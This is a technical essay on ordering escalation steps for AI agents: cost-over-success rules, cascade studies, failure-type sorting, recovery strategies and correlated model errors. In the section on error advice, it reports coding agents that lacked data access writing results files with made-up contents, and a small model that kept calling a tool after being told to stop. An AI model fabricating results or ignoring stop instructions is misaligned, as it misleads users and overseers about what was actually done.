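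The full version matters when results vary in quality, as drafts of a report do. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7, yet the best plan starts with omega, because a success there ends the search. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, and starting with alpha 55.9. If the company can develop only one technology, alpha is the better choice. A ladder with a tight limit on attempts may therefore need a different first step from one that can run to the end.

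Engineers use a similar rule to find faults. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, proved that if exactly one component is broken, a mechanic should test components in increasing order of test time divided by the probability of a fault. They compared this order with the orders two experienced motorcycle mechanics gave for five symptoms. By the mechanics' own estimates of times and probabilities, the rule cut the expected diagnosis time by an average of 14%. For one kind of rough idling, it fell from 50 minutes to 32, mainly because the mechanic had put the test for the most likely fault third, after a 30-minute test for an unlikely one.

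These savings are calculated, since nobody timed any repairs, and the mechanics may have had aims other than speed. The result held even when the estimates were off by up to a factor of 2.5. But the mechanics disagreed even about which faults were most common, perhaps because some worked on newer motorcycles than others. A builder should probably take success rates from the agent's own logs instead of asking an expert to guess them.

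Three extensions are useful for agents:

- *Steps that cost more when they fail.* Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search*, allowed a step to have one cost for success and another for failure. When steps succeed independently, the ratio uses the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs. A lookup that takes 1 second when it works but 30 seconds to time out, and works half the time, averages 15.5 seconds, or 31 per success. A tool that always takes 20 seconds and works 80% of the time needs only 25 per success and should go first.
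- *Repeated attempts at the same step.* *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* covers searches that can miss an object even when they look in the right box. The chance of success then falls after each miss, and the searcher recalculates the ratio. For the refund shop's payment service, a success costs about $2.90 on the first retry, $3.70 on the second and more than the $5 handover on the third, which again gives a limit of two retries.
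- *Checks on an answer.* *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) sorts tests by cost divided by the chance of the result that ends testing. If any rejection is final, a test suite that costs 4 and rejects 40% of answers should run before a format check that costs 1 and rejects 5%.

The basic rule depends on four assumptions. The agent can tell whether a step succeeded without using extra resources. Each step's chance of success is known and doesn't depend on which steps have already failed. A failed step leaves the task as it was. The agent runs one step at a time and can run them all if necessary. Agents often violate the first three.

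### When the agent cannot check success

The order of steps affects the cost and, if the check is imperfect, how many wrong results the agent keeps. For example, an imperfect check might accept every right answer from steps A and B but also a quarter of the wrong ones.

| Check and order | Average cost | Right answers | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check, A first | 3.40 | 92% | 0% |
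| Perfect check, B first | 3.10 | 92% | 0% |
| Imperfect check, A first | 2.80 | 74% | 21.5% |
| Imperfect check, B first | 3.08 | 91.5% | 4% |

Starting with A now looks cheaper only because the agent stops early on wrong answers. A is wrong so often that even a fairly good check misses many of its errors. Once a wrong answer costs more than about 1.6, roughly half the price of running B, starting with B is better overall. A builder who tunes a ladder on running cost alone could easily choose the worse order.

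Checking an answer can also cost money, so the agent may prefer to keep it unchecked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied a searcher who may take a box without opening it, which saves the fee but risks a disappointing reward. The best order and the best time to stop can then differ from Weitzman's.

### When later steps fail on the same tasks

Suppose B can solve every task that A can solve. If B fails, A will fail too, so putting A second adds cost without solving any more tasks. Putting A first avoids running B on 20% of tasks, which saves 0.6 on average, but running A costs 1. The best ladder is therefore B alone, with a cost of 3 and a success rate of 90%. When the steps were independent, adding A after B was worthwhile for any task worth more than 5.

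A step can save money by handling easy tasks before they reach a better step, or it can come after the better step and solve tasks that step could not. When the same tasks are hard for both steps, the second benefit shrinks much more than the first. In the refund example, the small model costs 1 cent and could save a 10-cent call on up to 80% of requests, so it can be worth having even if the strong model solves everything the small model does.

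Shared difficulty also makes the order harder to calculate, because each failure changes the chances of the remaining steps. Weitzman thought the best strategy could be very complicated in this case, but *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation prices still give the best order under a large class of rules for learning during the search. In practice, a builder can run all the steps on a sample of tasks and record which combinations succeed. Three steps have only six possible orders, so the builder can calculate the cost of each from the sample.

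### When a step changes the task

A failed step may leave the task in a worse state than before. An agent might email a customer the wrong amount or overwrite the only copy of a file. Weitzman's model can include a chance that opening a box causes an accident and ends the search with nothing.

Suppose a solved task is worth 40. With no risk of accidents, a ladder that starts with B is worth 33.7 on average after costs, and one that starts with A is worth 33.4. Now suppose B wrecks one task in ten beyond recovery. Starting with B is then worth 30.0, and starting with A is worth 30.5. A, the weaker step, now goes first because B can't wreck the tasks that A has already solved. The same reasoning favors trying reversible actions before irreversible ones, even when an irreversible action is somewhat more likely to work.

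Other steps help later steps succeed. Asking a customer for an order number solves nothing by itself, so the cost-over-success rule would put it last. For cases in which one step must come before another, Kadane and Simon treated a sequence of steps as a block with its own ratio. If asking and the lookup it makes possible each cost 1, and the lookup succeeds 80% of the time, the pair has a ratio of 2/0.8 = 2.5 and should go before B, whose ratio is 3.33.

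### How many models a cascade needs

These calculations don't show how many steps are useful with real models. Dylan Bouchard's study *Is Escalation Worth It?* tested this for cascades. It used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B, the cheapest per question, to GPT-4o, the most expensive per token. The five benchmarks covered exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA), short factual questions (SimpleQA), mathematics (MATH) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

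Bouchard used nine confidence scores, none of which required another model call. Five came from the probabilities a model assigned to the words in its answer. The other four came from small statistical models, two trained to predict whether the current answer was right and two trained to predict whether the next model would do better.

For each score and benchmark, Bouchard randomly split the questions in half 50 times. An exhaustive search on one half found the most accurate choice of models and thresholds at each of 500 budgets, with a limit of one, two, three, four or five models. Bouchard then tested those choices on the other half.

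Allowing a second model raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two gave no further gain in 118 of 135 comparisons. In the other 17, 14 on TriviaQA and three on MMLU, the gain was at most 0.43 points.

Part of the reason is overfitting. A search with more models to choose from always does at least as well on the questions it was tuned on, but some of that advantage is luck and disappears on new questions. To remove this effect, Bouchard also tuned and tested cascades on the same questions, using one of the scores. A third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget. With the same score and a limit of three models, only 0.07% to 7.5% of questions reached the third model, depending on the benchmark.

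The cheapest model was a poor first step. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1-8B cost about $7 per million questions and got 4.4% right, whereas GPT-4o cost about $356 and got 38.2% right. DeepSeek-V3 followed by GPT-4o was the best pair at more budgets than any other, even though the cost-over-success rule would put Llama first. This is probably because confidence scores fail to flag some wrong answers, and more of these get through when the first model is wrong 96% of the time.

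### Setting several thresholds together

A cascade of three models has two thresholds, and a builder has to divide the budget between them. Bouchard proved that, at the best setting, the last dollar spent at each threshold buys the same gain in accuracy. In symbols, for every threshold i,

(expected gain in accuracy from passing on) ÷ (expected cost of passing on) = λ,

where both averages cover only the borderline questions, those that reach step i and score exactly at its threshold. The gain and the cost include everything that happens later in the cascade, and λ is the same number throughout.

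Suppose another dollar spent at the first threshold adds two right answers, and another dollar at the second adds one. Raising the first threshold slightly and lowering the second to shift a dollar between them gains one right answer for the same total cost. The builder can repeat this until an extra dollar adds the same number of right answers at both thresholds. If an error costs L, that number should be 1/L, the same rule as for a single decision. For the refund shop, where an error costs $40, spending at each threshold should increase until one more right decision costs $40.

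Equal ratios don't guarantee the best setting, because another combination of thresholds may also satisfy the condition and do better. But Bouchard's search, which uses this condition, came within 0.12 points of the exhaustive search's average accuracy on new questions. The condition can also help check a hand-tuned ladder. If spending at one threshold adds far more accuracy per dollar than at another, the budget is poorly divided between them.

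### Why shared difficulty removes the gain from a third model

A score that predicts the current model's errors well may still be of little use for escalation. Bouchard derived an identity that explains this using AUROC, the measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. For two models it is

G = π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

G is the accuracy gained by passing the lowest-scoring questions to the second model instead of the same number of random questions, averaged over every share the cascade could pass on. The first and second models answer shares π₁ and π₂ of the questions correctly. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score for its own answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for the second model's answers. The gain depends on how much better the score predicts the first model's errors than the second model's. In a longer cascade, the answer from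 the remaining steps replaces the second model's answer, and G is multiplied by the share of questions that reach the step.

The small refund model is right on 80% of requests and the strong one on 90%. If A₁ is 0.8 and the small model's score is unrelated to the strong model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 4.8 points. If the score predicts both models' errors equally well, A₂ is also 0.8 and the gain falls to 2.1 points, because the strong model also gets many of the passed-on requests wrong.

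Bouchard tested this with the simulations mentioned earlier, building scores from the answer keys so that each had an AUROC of 0.9. One set of scores reflected only each model's own errors. The other sets also reflected shared difficulty, measured as the share of the other seven models that got the question wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for real scores use one of the nine scores, based on how strongly the model favored particular words.

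| Benchmark | Allowing a second model, real score | Allowing a third, real score | Allowing a third, simulated score for own errors | Allowing a third, simulated score with most shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.93 | −0.05 | +0.81 | −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | +5.72 | +0.05 | +1.07 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +2.80 | −0.08 | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | +8.22 | −0.10 | +0.57 | −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | +7.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

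The identity accounts for much of the change. On MATH, adding shared difficulty raised the first score's AUROC for the later answer's correctness from 0.67 to 0.93. The gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, so escalating questions at random would have worked better on average. A second effect appeared further along the cascade. Questions reach the second model because their first scores are low, so most of them are hard. If the second score also reflects difficulty, it varies less among these questions and is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

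Longer cascades might be worthwhile, but only with much better scores. In the two-model cascades that the search selected, the real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. Even when Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.8, MMLU was the only benchmark that gained from a third model each time he generated new scores. Changing the spacing of the middle models' prices made little difference with the real score, except on TriviaQA, where the gain reached 0.81 points under one arrangement.

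The evidence against a third model is strong for this kind of cascade, but the study covers a single pool of models, without the leading models of 2026, and mostly reports averages over many budgets. A longer cascade may do better at a particular budget, and policies that can skip models may behave differently. More importantly for agents, every step in the study answers the same question from the same prompt, and none can search a database, ask the customer for a receipt or approve an exception. A step that adds information or authority can solve tasks that every model in the pool would fail. The finding is therefore a reason to avoid a third similar model, but it doesn't limit every ladder to two steps.

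### Deciding whether to keep a middle step

The refund ladder has two models and a person, so the main question is whether requests that the small model passes on should go to the strong model or straight to the person. As calculated earlier, these requests cost an average of $6.20 each if the person decides them and $8.50 if the strong model does, because the strong model is right on only 79% of them. The strong model is therefore useful only if it can identify which requests to decide itself and which to pass to the person.

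Suppose the strong model keeps half of the requests and is right on 95% of those. The average cost per request is then $4.20, made up of $0.10 for the call, $1.00 for the model's errors and $3.10 for the half that go to the person. If the model's confidence score is no better than guessing, it is right on only 79% of the requests it keeps, and the average cost rises to $7.40. With the same model at the same price, the middle step saves $2.00 per request in the first case and adds $1.20 in the second.

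The person's 97% accuracy may not hold for requests that were too difficult for two models, so the shop should test the middle step. It can send a random sample of the requests that the first model passes on straight to the person, then compare the total cost, including the cost of errors, with that of the full ladder.

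## Matching the next step to the kind of failure

A fixed order of steps relies on average success rates, which can hide large differences between failures. Suppose half of an agent's failures are timeouts and half are missing permissions. If retrying fixes 80% of the timeouts and none of the missing permissions, its average success rate is 40%. An agent that could tell the two apart would retry only after a timeout. Whether sorting failures this way is worthwhile depends on how often the agent misidentifies one and on the consequences of each mistake.

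### Which steps help with which failures

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failed tool calls by what the agent should do next. After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the error message identifies a bad value, it should correct the value and call again. If the tool refuses access, it should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response, because the agent may need to try another path, use another command or ask a person. The table below extends this approach to failures that don't come from a tool.

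| Failure | What can help | What mostly adds delay |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A retry after a short wait; an equivalent tool | A stronger model, unless it can find another route |
| Malformed tool call | Correcting the call from the error message; a stronger model if that fails | Sending the same call again; a person |
| Outdated information | A new search or a fresh look at the source | A stronger model with the same old document |
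| Missing permission | A person who can grant the permission or do the task | Retries, rewording, a stronger model |
| Ambiguous request | A question to whoever made the request | Retries; a stronger model, if nothing on record settles the meaning |
| Task beyond the model | A stronger model, a specialized tool or an expert | Repeated attempts by the same model |
| Emergency | Immediate handover to someone who can act | Every step before the handover |

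Retrying after a timeout is risky if the call changes something. A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. A payment may still have gone through, and a second call could charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting automatic retries to calls that only read data, calls that are safe to repeat, and calls to systems that discard duplicates. In other cases, the agent should check whether the original call took effect before trying again.

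Outdated information is harder to notice because it produces no error message. A stronger model may reason better but still quote the wrong price if it is working from last year's price list.

Changing the prompt cannot give an agent a permission it lacks, so the agent needs to ask the right person. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), a design proposal with only small-sample tests so far, separates the information and tools an agent can use from the decisions it may approve. For example, a refund agent that cannot open the order database needs to ask an administrator, while one that can see the order but may not approve a $400 refund needs to ask a manager.

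When a request is ambiguous, the agent may only need to ask a short question. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order" and the records don't show which one they mean, a stronger model still has only a one-in-two chance of choosing correctly, but the customer can easily say which order to cancel.

### What sorting saves and what mistakes cost

Suppose a retry costs 1 unit, a strong model 3 and a person 20, and half of all failures are timeouts and half are missing permissions. A retry fixes 80% of timeouts, and the strong model fixes half of the remaining timeouts by finding another route. Only the person can fix a missing permission, and the person always fixes both kinds of failure.

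A ladder that tries the retry, then the strong model, then the person costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.6 for a timeout and 1 + 3 + 20 = 24 for a missing permission. An agent that always identifies the kind of failure correctly uses this ladder for timeouts and sends missing permissions straight to the person.

| Policy | Timeout | Missing permission | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, strong model, person | 3.6 | 24 | 13.8 |
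| Retry, person | 5 | 21 | 13.0 |
| Perfect sorting | 3.6 | 20 | 11.8 |

Perfect sorting saves 2.0 per failure compared with the three-step ladder. Now suppose the agent misclassifies a share e of each kind. A timeout that goes straight to the person costs 20 instead of 3.6, a loss of 16.4. A missing permission that goes through the whole ladder costs 24 instead of 20, a loss of 4. The average loss per mistake is 10.2, so sorting costs

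11.8 + 10.2e.

This reaches 13.8 when e is 2.0/10.2, or about 20%. Beyond that point, the agent would do better not to sort at all.

For these failures, a fixed ladder with just a retry and the person is better than the three-step ladder. After an unsuccessful retry, five out of six remaining failures are missing permissions, so the strong model fixes only one in twelve. Trying it costs 3 and saves an average of 1.67 in the person's time. The shorter ladder costs 13.0, and sorting beats it only if the agent misclassifies fewer than about 12% of failures. A builder who compares a sorting rule with a poor fixed ladder will overrate the rule.

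The benefit of sorting also depends on the mix of failures. If 90% are timeouts, the three-step ladder costs 5.64 and perfect sorting costs 5.24. Sorting then loses its advantage once the agent misclassifies about 3% of failures, because most of its mistakes send a timeout to a person, which is expensive.

The agent can leave failures it is unsure about on the fixed two-step ladder. Skipping the retry saves 1 if a permission is missing but loses 15 if the failure was a timeout, so the agent should go straight to the person only when it is at least 94% sure that a permission is missing. An explicit refusal of access can justify that much confidence, but a message such as "request failed" is too vague.

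### Telling a model what kind of error it has

Even when the software around a model classifies an error correctly, the model may not act on that classification. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first study, they gave each model 60 synthetic scenarios with temporary, correctable and unrecoverable errors. The error appeared either in the tool's reply or in a note in the user's earlier message, with or without a sentence of advice. For a temporary error, for example, the advice was that retrying the same call would probably work.

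Five of the six main models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary failures when the error stayed in the tool's reply without advice. When the error appeared in a note instead, the same five nearly always took the right action after temporary and correctable errors.

That version of the note also removed the failed call from the conversation. As a result, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after unrecoverable errors, in all 60 cases even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 when the note was in a new user message after the failed call. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with no note, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed it. Builders should therefore keep the failed call in the conversation and test whether the agent stops as well as whether it retries.

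The models were told what to do in these tests, so the tests measured how well they followed advice, not how well they diagnosed errors. Woo and colleagues then had software classify the errors and add the advice. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures, this raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The gain came mostly from temporary faults. For permanent faults, a pass meant only that the agent had stopped.

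The software gave correct advice for 29.8% of the visible errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the other 66.3%, so about 12% of the advice it gave was wrong. In the invented example, that error rate would make sorting cost about as much as the two-step ladder. Mistakes may do less harm in ToolMaze, which has no step that involves a person at a cost of 20.

Better classification might help considerably. Another program, which had the correct label for every injected fault, did 16.8 points better than the automatic classifier with the smaller models and 18.5 points better with the larger ones. The programs also placed the advice differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accurate classification.

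On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the automatic advice had no measurable effect. The estimates were −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones, and the program that knew every fault did no better. Loud/Quiet scores the final state of a multi-turn task, and fixing one step may not change that state. So sorting failures can improve the next action without improving the result the user sees.

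Advice helped most clearly in a small trial with a coding agent whose data service refused access. With advice, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, after a single request each. Without it, one model reported the problem in 67% of its runs and the other in 50%. In the remaining runs, the agent had no data but still wrote a results file with made-up contents. A ladder that keeps retrying after a refusal may therefore lead to made-up results as well as wasted money. The trial had only six tasks per model, and the advice helped less consistently with temporary faults. The larger model passed every run with advice and half without, but the smaller one passed 33% with advice and 50% without.

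### A table of repairs or a model that reads the error

Matching by rule works only for failures the rules cover. Babu and Agrawal's orchestrator did well with a table of repairs, but they wrote both the table and the test tasks. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) compared a smaller table with a model that reads the error log and chooses its own repair.

The agent writes scripts for MAPDL, a program that engineers use to simulate how structures respond to loads and heat. Its full ladder applies fixed rules, then has a model rewrite the script, then adds context, and finally calls a person. The experiment compared no recovery, rules alone and model repair alone, but did not test the full ladder. Each method ran three times on each of 50 simple tasks, for 450 runs in total.

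The table had four rules. After a meshing failure, for example, the agent doubled the size of the elements into which the simulation divides the structure. When a calculation did not converge, the agent added smaller steps.

| | No recovery | Rules only | Model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Runs completed | 69.33% | 77.33% | 92.67% |
| Human rating of the result, out of 4 | 2.74 | 3.17 | 3.59 |

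A run counted as "completed" if it produced at least one image of its results, even if the results were wrong. The human ratings are a better measure of quality, and on those the model beat both rules and no recovery. The difference between rules and no recovery was small enough to be due to chance.

The model could try to repair a script three times and the rules only once, which could explain much of the gap. If each method's first attempt succeeded as often as the runs without recovery, the rules repaired about 26% of the failures and the model about 76%. The model would reach 76% after three repair attempts if each one fixed 38% of the remaining failures. It would then still be better than the rules per repair attempt, but by much less than the completion rates suggest. Extra attempts would probably have helped the rules less, since a fixed patch makes the same kind of change each time.

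The result favors a single flexible repair step over a short list of special cases. The model chooses a repair based on the log, so it can respond to errors that no rule covers. The experiment doesn't show whether running the rules first would save money, which was the purpose of the original ladder. A rule that costs almost nothing may be worth running first even if it fixes only a quarter of failures, as long as a wrong patch doesn't make the script harder to repair.

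### Repairs that break working runs

The invented example assumes that an unnecessary retry carries a penalty of 1 and does no other harm. A real repair can also cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured this by copying an agent's run at one point and continuing it twice, once with a repair and once without. They counted a rescue when only the repaired copy succeeded and a harm when only the unrepaired copy did.

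The agent, built on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through a run, the experimenters either replaced the agent's current observation with the one from two actions earlier or left the correct observation in place. The repair was a refresh, in which the agent looked at its surroundings again.

In a group of 106 tasks, refreshing after an outdated observation rescued 17 runs and harmed 10, a net effect of +6.6 percentage points. Refreshing after a correct observation rescued 2 and harmed 6, a net effect of −3.8 points. Neither effect is large enough to rule out chance. In a separate group of 100 tasks, the net effects were +4 points and zero, respectively. Because rescues and harms offset each other in the average, a builder who tracks only overall success could miss the runs that a repair breaks.

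Asking the agent to replan without a new observation was worse, lowering success by 14.9 points in runs with correct observations and raising it by only 1.5 points in runs with outdated ones. A prompt such as "reconsider your plan" can make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise have completed, even though it may look harmless as an early step on a ladder.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the information from a refresh wasn't the only source of its benefit. In one comparison, a refresh rescued ten tasks, and eight of those were still rescued when the agent took the same action but could not see the result. The reason is unclear, but a repair may not work for the reason given in the table of failures.

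They then trained a rule to decide when to refresh. It estimates the chance that the agent has received a faulty observation and the chances of success with and without a refresh. It refreshes at most once per run, and only if a fault seems likely, failure seems likely enough, and the expected benefit exceeds twice the risk of harm. Recognizing an error isn't enough to justify a refresh, because some errors don't affect the outcome and others can't be repaired.

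The test used 75 new tasks under four conditions: a correct observation, an observation one action old, an observation two actions old, and no observation. Over these 300 episodes, the rule raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, turning 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. Most of the gain came from observations two actions old, where success rose from 60.00% to 69.33%. The rule never refreshed after a correct observation.

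A simpler rule did almost as well. It refreshed whenever an observation looked faulty, without predicting whether a refresh would help. When tuned to refresh about as often as the full rule, it gained 2.00 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The 1.00-point difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance. The test did not include a policy of always refreshing.

Three-quarters of the test episodes had a faulty observation, probably a far higher share than most agents encounter in deployment. If only 5% of an agent's runs had an observation two actions out of date, a gain of 9.33 points on those runs would raise overall success by less than half a point. A builder would have to weigh that gain against the work of collecting paired runs and training the rule.

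### One recovery for every interruption

Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, provide some of the best evidence for a fixed choice of recovery method, although they also found that the best method depends on the failure. They interrupted agents with temporary faults, either a tool error, a tool timeout, a malformed model reply or a rate limit. The agent could then restart the task, resume where it had stopped, resume with a description of the tools' current state, or roll back and repeat only the interrupted turn.

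One study compared recovery options by energy per successful task, which includes the energy of failed runs. After one kind of late tool error, resuming used less energy per run than rolling back (1,208 joules versus 1,295), but it succeeded in 24 of 30 runs, compared with 27 for rolling back. Resuming therefore used more energy per success, at 1,510 joules versus 1,439.

Timing determined whether restarting or resuming was better. Let S be the energy spent before the failure and E the energy of a full run after a restart. The chances of success are p_R after restarting and p_K after resuming. Resuming should need about E − S to finish the work, plus some extra energy Δ. Restarting costs less per success when

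(S + E)/p_R < (E + Δ)/p_K,

which rearranges to

S < (p_R/p_K − 1)E + (p_R/p_K)Δ.

Restarting is worthwhile if the failures and extra effort it avoids outweigh the work it throws away. In the main study, on 30 tasks with the Qwen3 30B model, restarting after early failures succeeded in 112 of 120 runs, compared with 91 for resuming. The agent had spent only 160–270 joules before these failures, and restarting used 22% less energy per success than resuming. Before late failures, the agent had spent 670–760 joules, and resuming used 24% less energy per success than restarting.

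A rule that sorts failures by type could exploit this difference, but always rolling back, which discards at most one turn of work, could be a good compromise. When the server still had its stored computation from earlier prompts, always rolling back used on average 6.5% more energy per success than the best choice for each type and time of failure, and at most 18% more. Always resuming used 15.2% more on average, and always restarting used 18.7% more.

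Panigrahy and colleagues then tested a rule on new tasks. The rule used the type of failure and the number of calls so far to predict which recovery would need the least new prompt processing. It used 7.6% less energy per success than always resuming and 22.0% less than always restarting. But it chose to roll back with stored computation in 98 of 111 decisions, so a policy of always doing that would have made the same choice 88% of the time.

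They did not run that fixed policy on the new tasks, but they did run a version that cleared the stored computation before rolling back. The rule used 3.2% less energy than this version, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main study, keeping the stored computation saved 3.0% by itself. Most or all of the rule's small advantage may therefore come from keeping the stored computation, and little from choosing among recoveries.

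The other 13 decisions were all to resume after a late failure, and 12 of them followed malformed replies. A builder could match most of these decisions with a fixed rollback and one exception for late malformed replies. Builders still need to test their own agent to find the best default, because with two other models, resuming used less energy than the tested alternatives after late tool failures. The study also covered only temporary faults, on tasks that the models usually solved. The agent could restore its tools to an earlier state, but rolling back a conversation doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

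### Emergencies and callers the system cannot understand

An emergency can justify an exception to the ladder even if the agent recognizes emergencies poorly, because a delay can do so much harm. Suppose a gas company's agent receives a message that may be about a leak. If treating a real leak as a routine request costs 10,000 on average and handing the message to a person costs 20, the handover is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak exceeds 0.2%. Of the messages right at that threshold, 499 out of 500 would be false alarms. The company needs staff who can handle these quickly, or reports of real leaks will be delayed in the queue.

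Some people in urgent need may not be able to make the agent understand them at all. This happened in a 2026 case, although it did not involve an emergency call. Judith Butterfield, 71, had a stroke that affected her speech. She tried five times to book an appointment through EMMA, the AI receptionist at her practice in Armthorpe, near Doncaster in England, according to NR Times' *Stroke survivor ‘upset and frustrated’ that AI receptionist couldn’t understand her* (2026). Digital Trends' *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* traces the account to her interview with the BBC. She eventually registered with another practice, and the Armthorpe practice has since stopped using EMMA.

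The details of her calls come only from her own account, but a local patient watchdog found the same kind of problem. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) reports that the most common complaint was that EMMA could not understand callers. One patient could not get it to understand her answers in four separate calls. The watchdog notes that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong, so the complaints don't show how often calls fail. Some practices reported better access with the system, and the watchdog concluded that the results depended heavily on how each practice set it up and supported it.

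EMMA's maker, QuantumLoopAI, says callers can ask for a person at any time and that calls EMMA does not understand should go to reception, according to Dagens PS's *Patienterna lägger på*. The published accounts don't establish why these fallbacks didn't help Butterfield. A spoken request for a person is an unreliable trigger if the system has trouble with the caller's speech. A keypress or an automatic transfer after two unintelligible answers would work even if the system couldn't understand the caller.

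A practice can also send some callers to reception before any failure occurs. QuantumLoopAI says practices can set this up for particular patients, according to Digital Trends. Practices may already know which patients need it because, as The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* points out, NHS rules have required them to identify and meet patients' communication needs since 2016.

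## Counting the errors and losses that build up across steps

A ladder makes an error whenever one of its steps keeps a wrong result. Only one step can keep the result of a given task, so the errors of the separate steps add up:

total error rate = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ

For each step, r is the chance that a task reaches it, and e is the chance that the step then keeps a wrong result. The last step cannot pass a task on, so it keeps all its errors.

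### A count for 1,000 refund requests

In the refund example, the small model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 requests. Suppose it escalates 140 of these, along with 80 that it had right. It keeps the other 780, including 60 errors.

The strong model gets 98 of the 140 requests and 76 of the 80 right, which gives the 79% success rate assumed earlier. It passes 23 of its 46 errors and 24 of its correct decisions to the person, who gets 43 of these 47 requests right. It does not pass on the other 23 errors.

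| Step | Requests received | Requests kept | Errors kept | Error rate among kept requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 780 | 60 | 7.7% | $10 |
| Strong model | 220 | 173 | 23 | 13.3% | $22 |
| Person | 47 | 47 | 4 | 8.5% | $235 |
| Whole ladder | 1,000 | 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% | $267 |

The strong model has the highest error rate on the requests it keeps, but the small model makes most of the errors because it keeps many more requests. A builder who compared only error rates would improve the wrong step first.

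The next table compares the ladder with other arrangements, counting each error as a $40 loss.

| Arrangement | Errors | Running cost | Running cost plus errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 200 | $10 | $8,010 |
| Both models, no person | 106 | $32 | $4,272 |
| Strong model alone | 100 | $100 | $4,100 |
| Both models and the person | 87 | $267 | $3,747 |
| Strong model, then the person | 81 | $335 | $3,575 |

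The last row shows the result if the strong model decides every request except the same 47, which it passes to the person. The strong model makes 100 errors when working alone, 46 on the requests that the small model would have passed on and 54 on the other 780. The small model makes 60 errors on those 780, so removing it avoids six errors and costs another $68, or about $11 per error avoided. The small model is worth keeping only if an error costs less than that.

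Even a perfect person at the last step would remove only four errors, because only 47 requests get that far and nobody reviews the 60 errors that the small model keeps. If the small model passed on 20 of those 60, and the strong model got 70% of them right, as it does with the 140 it already receives, the ladder would make at least 14 fewer errors. The net gain would be smaller, because a stricter trigger would also pass on more decisions that were already correct, and the strong model gets about 5% of those wrong.

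The 70% may also be too optimistic, because the strong model may repeat the errors that the small model was most confident about.

### When models make the same mistakes

In the refund count, requests that are hard for the small model also tend to be hard for the strong model. The strong model is wrong on 30% of the requests that the small model got wrong, but on only 5% of the passed-on requests that the small model got right. Two models can also give the same wrong answer. This matters most when one model checks another, because the checker is likely to approve a mistake that it would have made itself.

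*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the second, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this agreement, since accurate models would then choose the same correct answer and have it marked wrong.

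Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader because it counted mistakes they shared with the grader as correct. A strong model that checks a weaker one on an escalation ladder can overrate it for the same reason.

Later studies found that models' errors overlap similarly on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a ladder could approach that figure only if it had a check that could identify the right answer.

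Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By the paper's estimate, all 17 together carried about as much weight as three independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Surprising events raise such correlations by pushing every forecaster's error in the same direction, but the paper cites only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

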